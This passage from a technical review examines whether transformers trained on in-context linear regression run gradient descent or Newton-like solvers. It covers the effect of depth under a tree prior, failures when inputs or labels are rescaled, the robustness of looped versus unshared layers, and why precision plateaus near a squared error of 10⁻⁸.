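Trained networks behaved largely as predicted. With a Gaussian prior, deep and one-layer networks had about the same error. With the tree prior, the deep networks did best, though not as well as the adaptive strategy in the theory. Raj and Reddy also took the keys a network had computed for one w and inserted them while it processed a prompt with a different w. The error rose sharply if the two tree paths separated near the root and the swap began in an early layer, but hardly changed if the paths separated late or the swap affected only late layers. This is good causal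 evidence that the later layers use what the earlier ones computed. The main experiments used a purpose-built architecture, but the swap had the same effect in a conventional linear-attention network, and depth also helped in conventional softmax networks.

Adaptive inference does not explain the match with Newton's method, because Fu and colleagues drew w from a Gaussian, for which the theory predicts no gain from depth. The theory also assumes inputs with identity covariance and unlimited prompts, so S is a multiple of the identity and needs no real inversion. Depth helps in Fu and colleagues' experiments because short prompts make S ill-conditioned. Adaptive measurement also stops helping once one layer can pass on all the coordinates of w, and w has only 20 coordinates, compared with 256 numbers in the hidden state.

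The account matters more for tasks with other priors. In Raj and Reddy's example, each adaptive measurement roughly halves the error until noise limits further improvement. The error therefore shrinks geometrically over layers, although the network solves no system of equations. Part of the improvement on the nonlinear tasks could arise in a similar way.

### Step sizes stored in the weights

Fixed step sizes make a solver sensitive to the scale of its inputs. Each GD step multiplies the error along an eigenvector of S with eigenvalue λ by 1 − ηλ. Suppose training has set η so that ηλ = 1 in the steepest direction. If the inputs become three times as large, λ becomes nine times as large, and each step multiplies the error in that direction by −8. If the inputs become a third as large, the factor is 8/9, and 24 per cent of the error remains after 12 steps. Von Oswald and colleagues had already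 found that a single trained layer and a GD step both failed in this way on inputs that were too large.

Iterative Newton avoided this problem in the experiments because Fu and colleagues computed α from each prompt's own S. Tripling the inputs multiplies S² by 81 and divides α by 81, so the first residual, I − αS², and the number of steps needed stay the same. With a fixed α, Newton's method would diverge even faster than GD because it squares the residual at every step. The Newton construction in k + 8 layers has this weakness because α is part of its weights. Computing η from the prompt would protect GD equally well. A rescaling test shows whether a network adapts its scale to the data, but it does not distinguish first-order from second-order methods.

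Linear attention that updates only the labels always fails at some scale. The polynomial argument of Gatmiry and colleagues implies that, for any 12 such layers and any prompt, multiplying the example inputs and labels by some factor between 1 and about 12 makes the answer wrong by at least a quarter. Networks that also update their inputs can in principle handle a much wider range of scales, but training does not necessarily teach them to.

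In the networks of Lutz and colleagues, the EAGLE update has a second-order rate, but its trained constants depend on Λ, the largest eigenvalue of S in a training batch. A calculation with those constants shows that the first layer removes 95 per cent of the error in a direction with eigenvalue Λ/2. If the inputs are twice as large, that eigenvalue becomes 2Λ, and the first layer multiplies the error by −2.8. The first layer shrinks every eigenvalue in the training range to at most 0.15Λ, and the second layer's constants are set for eigenvalues of that size. This eigenvalue is still 2Λ, so the second layer multiplies the error by about −25, which makes it some 70 times its original size.

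### Shifted prompts and shared weights

Stored step sizes can also fail on problems inside the training range. Suppose every training prompt has S = I or S = 8I. A two-layer network can solve both kinds exactly with step sizes 1 and 1/8, because it multiplies the error on a prompt with S = sI by (1 − s)(1 − s/8). But at s = 1.5 this network leaves 41 per cent of the error, and at s = 4.5 it increases the error by half.

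Gatmiry and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem about label-only linear attention. Their training distribution contains L different matrices S, and each of the L layers solves one of them exactly, so the training loss is zero. All but one of the matrices have small eigenvalues, so the corresponding layers take large steps. On a problem with larger eigenvalues, each of these layers at least triples the error. With 12 layers, the squared error can grow by a factor of about 9¹¹, or 31 billion.

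This is why the theorem can prove failure under exponentially small shifts. The shift is small because very few prompts have to change, although those prompts change a lot. One prompt in billions can dominate the average error. The theorem also proves only that some set of weights with the lowest possible training loss behaves this way, not that training would find those weights. A distribution with L different matrices is also much less varied than the random prompts of Fu and colleagues.

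A looped transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly, is safer. With one step size η, the fraction of the error left after L loops is |1 − ηs|ᴸ. If |1 − ηs| is below 1 at s = 1 and at s = 8, it is below 1 for every s between them.

The general theorem for looped networks assumes that, in every direction, training prompts come close to the upper eigenvalue limit β with at least some minimum probability. Too large a step would make the error grow rapidly on those prompts, so the weights with the lowest training loss cannot produce steps that large. Those weights therefore work for any distribution of problems whose eigenvalues lie between the lower limit and a value slightly below β. The theorem does not cover eigenvalues above β, so it does not guarantee that weight sharing protects against inputs much larger than those in training.

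The robustness theorem bounds the error by the smaller of two terms, but its proof supports only the larger. For 20 dimensions and a hundredfold range of eigenvalues, one of these terms falls below 0.001 only after nearly 1,000 loops, so the guaranteed solver is about as slow as plain GD. A fast looped network does exist, because the Newton construction repeats one layer apart from its eight extra layers. The theorem does not apply to that network, because its layers change more than the labels.

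Gatmiry and colleagues trained label-only networks on ten-dimensional problems with two, five or nine values of s between 1 and 8, then tested them on values up to 0.5 away from those. The looped networks were more robust in every case, and the difference was largest with two training values. All the covariances were multiples of the identity, so the tests varied the scale of the problems but did not include stretched ones.

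Another of their theorems shows that, in a label-only linear network, the error can change steadily in one direction from layer to layer on every possible problem only if all layers have the same weights. If two layers take different steps in some direction, there is an eigenvalue at which one reduces the error and the other increases it. A smooth error curve on prompts like those in training may therefore become irregular on other prompts. Nobody has reported the best-matching Newton steps for the 12-layer softmax network on prompts unlike those in training.

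### Larger labels

Rescaling only the labels is an even simpler test, because it leaves S unchanged. Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, trained a 12-layer softmax transformer on prompts with 20 examples in five dimensions. The singular values of X ranged from 1 to 5, so κ of S was 25. At test time they drew larger weight vectors w, which made the labels larger. A tenfold increase in scale raised the mean squared error by a factor of 10⁸.

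None of the solvers compared here would do this. In GD, iterative Newton, CG and GD++, multiplying the labels by ten multiplies the predictions and errors by ten, so the squared error rises by a factor of 100. The network's error rose a million times more than that, so it was not running any of these solvers outside its training range. It may still approximate one within that range, because softmax and feed-forward parts can approximate multiplication closely for numbers of the size seen in training and badly for others.

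Gatmiry and colleagues note that earlier studies found transformers can handle some changes in the distribution of inputs and of w. Those studies did not aim for such small errors, however. Liu and colleagues also tested a different network from the one Fu and colleagues used. Fu and colleagues could repeat the test on their own network without any new training.

Removing softmax does not guarantee generality either. Liu and colleagues trained two three-layer networks, built only from additions and multiplications, to compute the gradient for a single GD step. One used linear attention and the other used BaseConv, a design based on gated convolutions. Both learned the gradient with a mean squared error of about 10⁻¹³. The researchers then ran many GD steps with each network's output in place of the true gradient. On larger labels, BaseConv's accuracy fell 10,000 times less than the transformer's.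 The linear-attention network did almost as badly as the transformer, and its estimates eventually diverged.

### Where the precision stops

Convergence in the 12-layer network of Fu and colleagues slows after layer 8, which they attribute to how little loss is left to remove. Liu and colleagues trained separate softmax networks of up to 64 layers to study much smaller errors, again with 20 examples in five dimensions. At first, as in the earlier study, the error fell faster with each added layer than GD's error falls with each step. The gains then shrank until networks with 32 and 64 layers differed very little, and the best mean squared error was about 10⁻⁸. GD kept improving to the limit of single-precision arithmetic, almost a million times lower.

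This plateau is hard to reconcile with a second-order rate at high precision. A mean squared error of 10⁻⁸ corresponds to a typical error of 10⁻⁴, and one more Newton step should roughly double the number of correct digits, but 32 more layers barely reduced the error. Even plain GD would eventually reach a lower error than these networks. For Gaussian inputs of this shape, the standard estimate of κ is 9. With that κ and the best step size, GD reaches a relative squared error of 10⁻⁸ in about 40 steps, and a 64-layer network that took one such step per layer would reach about 4 × 10⁻¹³.

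Liu and colleagues traced the plateau partly to multiplication, which GD and Newton's method both need at every step. Two-layer transformers learned to copy numbers and apply linear maps with a mean squared error of 10⁻⁸, but an eight-layer transformer reached only 10⁻⁶ when multiplying pairs of numbers. They also proved that a single softmax head in one layer cannot square its inputs exactly for all values. Layer normalization raised the error more than a thousandfold in networks that learned a few GD steps.

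Training is the other obstacle to high precision. A BaseConv network with hand-set weights ran GD accurately to about 10⁻¹³, and rounding errors did not build up noticeably even over 100 layers. But BaseConv networks trained on the whole regression task did as badly as transformers. Each training update uses a small random batch of prompts, and once the loss is very low, the gradients from different batches point in almost unrelated directions, so the loss stops falling even though the gradients are not zero. Liu and colleagues overcame this for a single GD step by averaging successive updates and adjusting the learning rate according to how closely the gradients from different batches agreed. With the same method, they trained networks to perform up to four GD steps at once with an error of 10⁻¹⁰, but could not train deeper networks stably.

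These findings support a modified version of Fu and colleagues' explanation. Improving the late layers may lower the loss, but noise during training may hide the benefit. Difficulty with exact multiplication is a less likely cause of the slowdown after layer 8, because the similar network of Garg and colleagues still had a squared error of 0.0006 after 40 examples, far above the plateau at 10⁻⁸.

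Rounding also limits iterative Newton, but it does not explain the plateau. If S is invertible and M differs from its inverse by a small error E, the next exact update leaves an error of −ESE, so the method reduces earlier errors. Each update also adds new rounding errors, whose relative size is roughly κ times the precision of the arithmetic. In single precision with κ = 9, that is about 10⁻⁶. Its square, 10⁻¹², is 10,000 times smaller than the transformers' plateau. With κ near ten million, no correct digits would remain.

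Rounding errors that build up on short prompts probably spoiled the last Newton steps on ill-conditioned data, and they seem to have affected the identity-covariance heatmaps too. For layer 12 of the eight-head network, the similarity of errors falls from 0.994 at step 21 to 0.993 and then 0.990. For the one-head network, it falls from 0.992 to 0.991 and then 0.984. Two different transformers are unlikely to diverge from Newton's method at the same step, so the fault is more likely in the Newton run. In that case, the heatmaps could not have matched any layer to many more than 21 Newton steps, however accurate the layer's predictions were.
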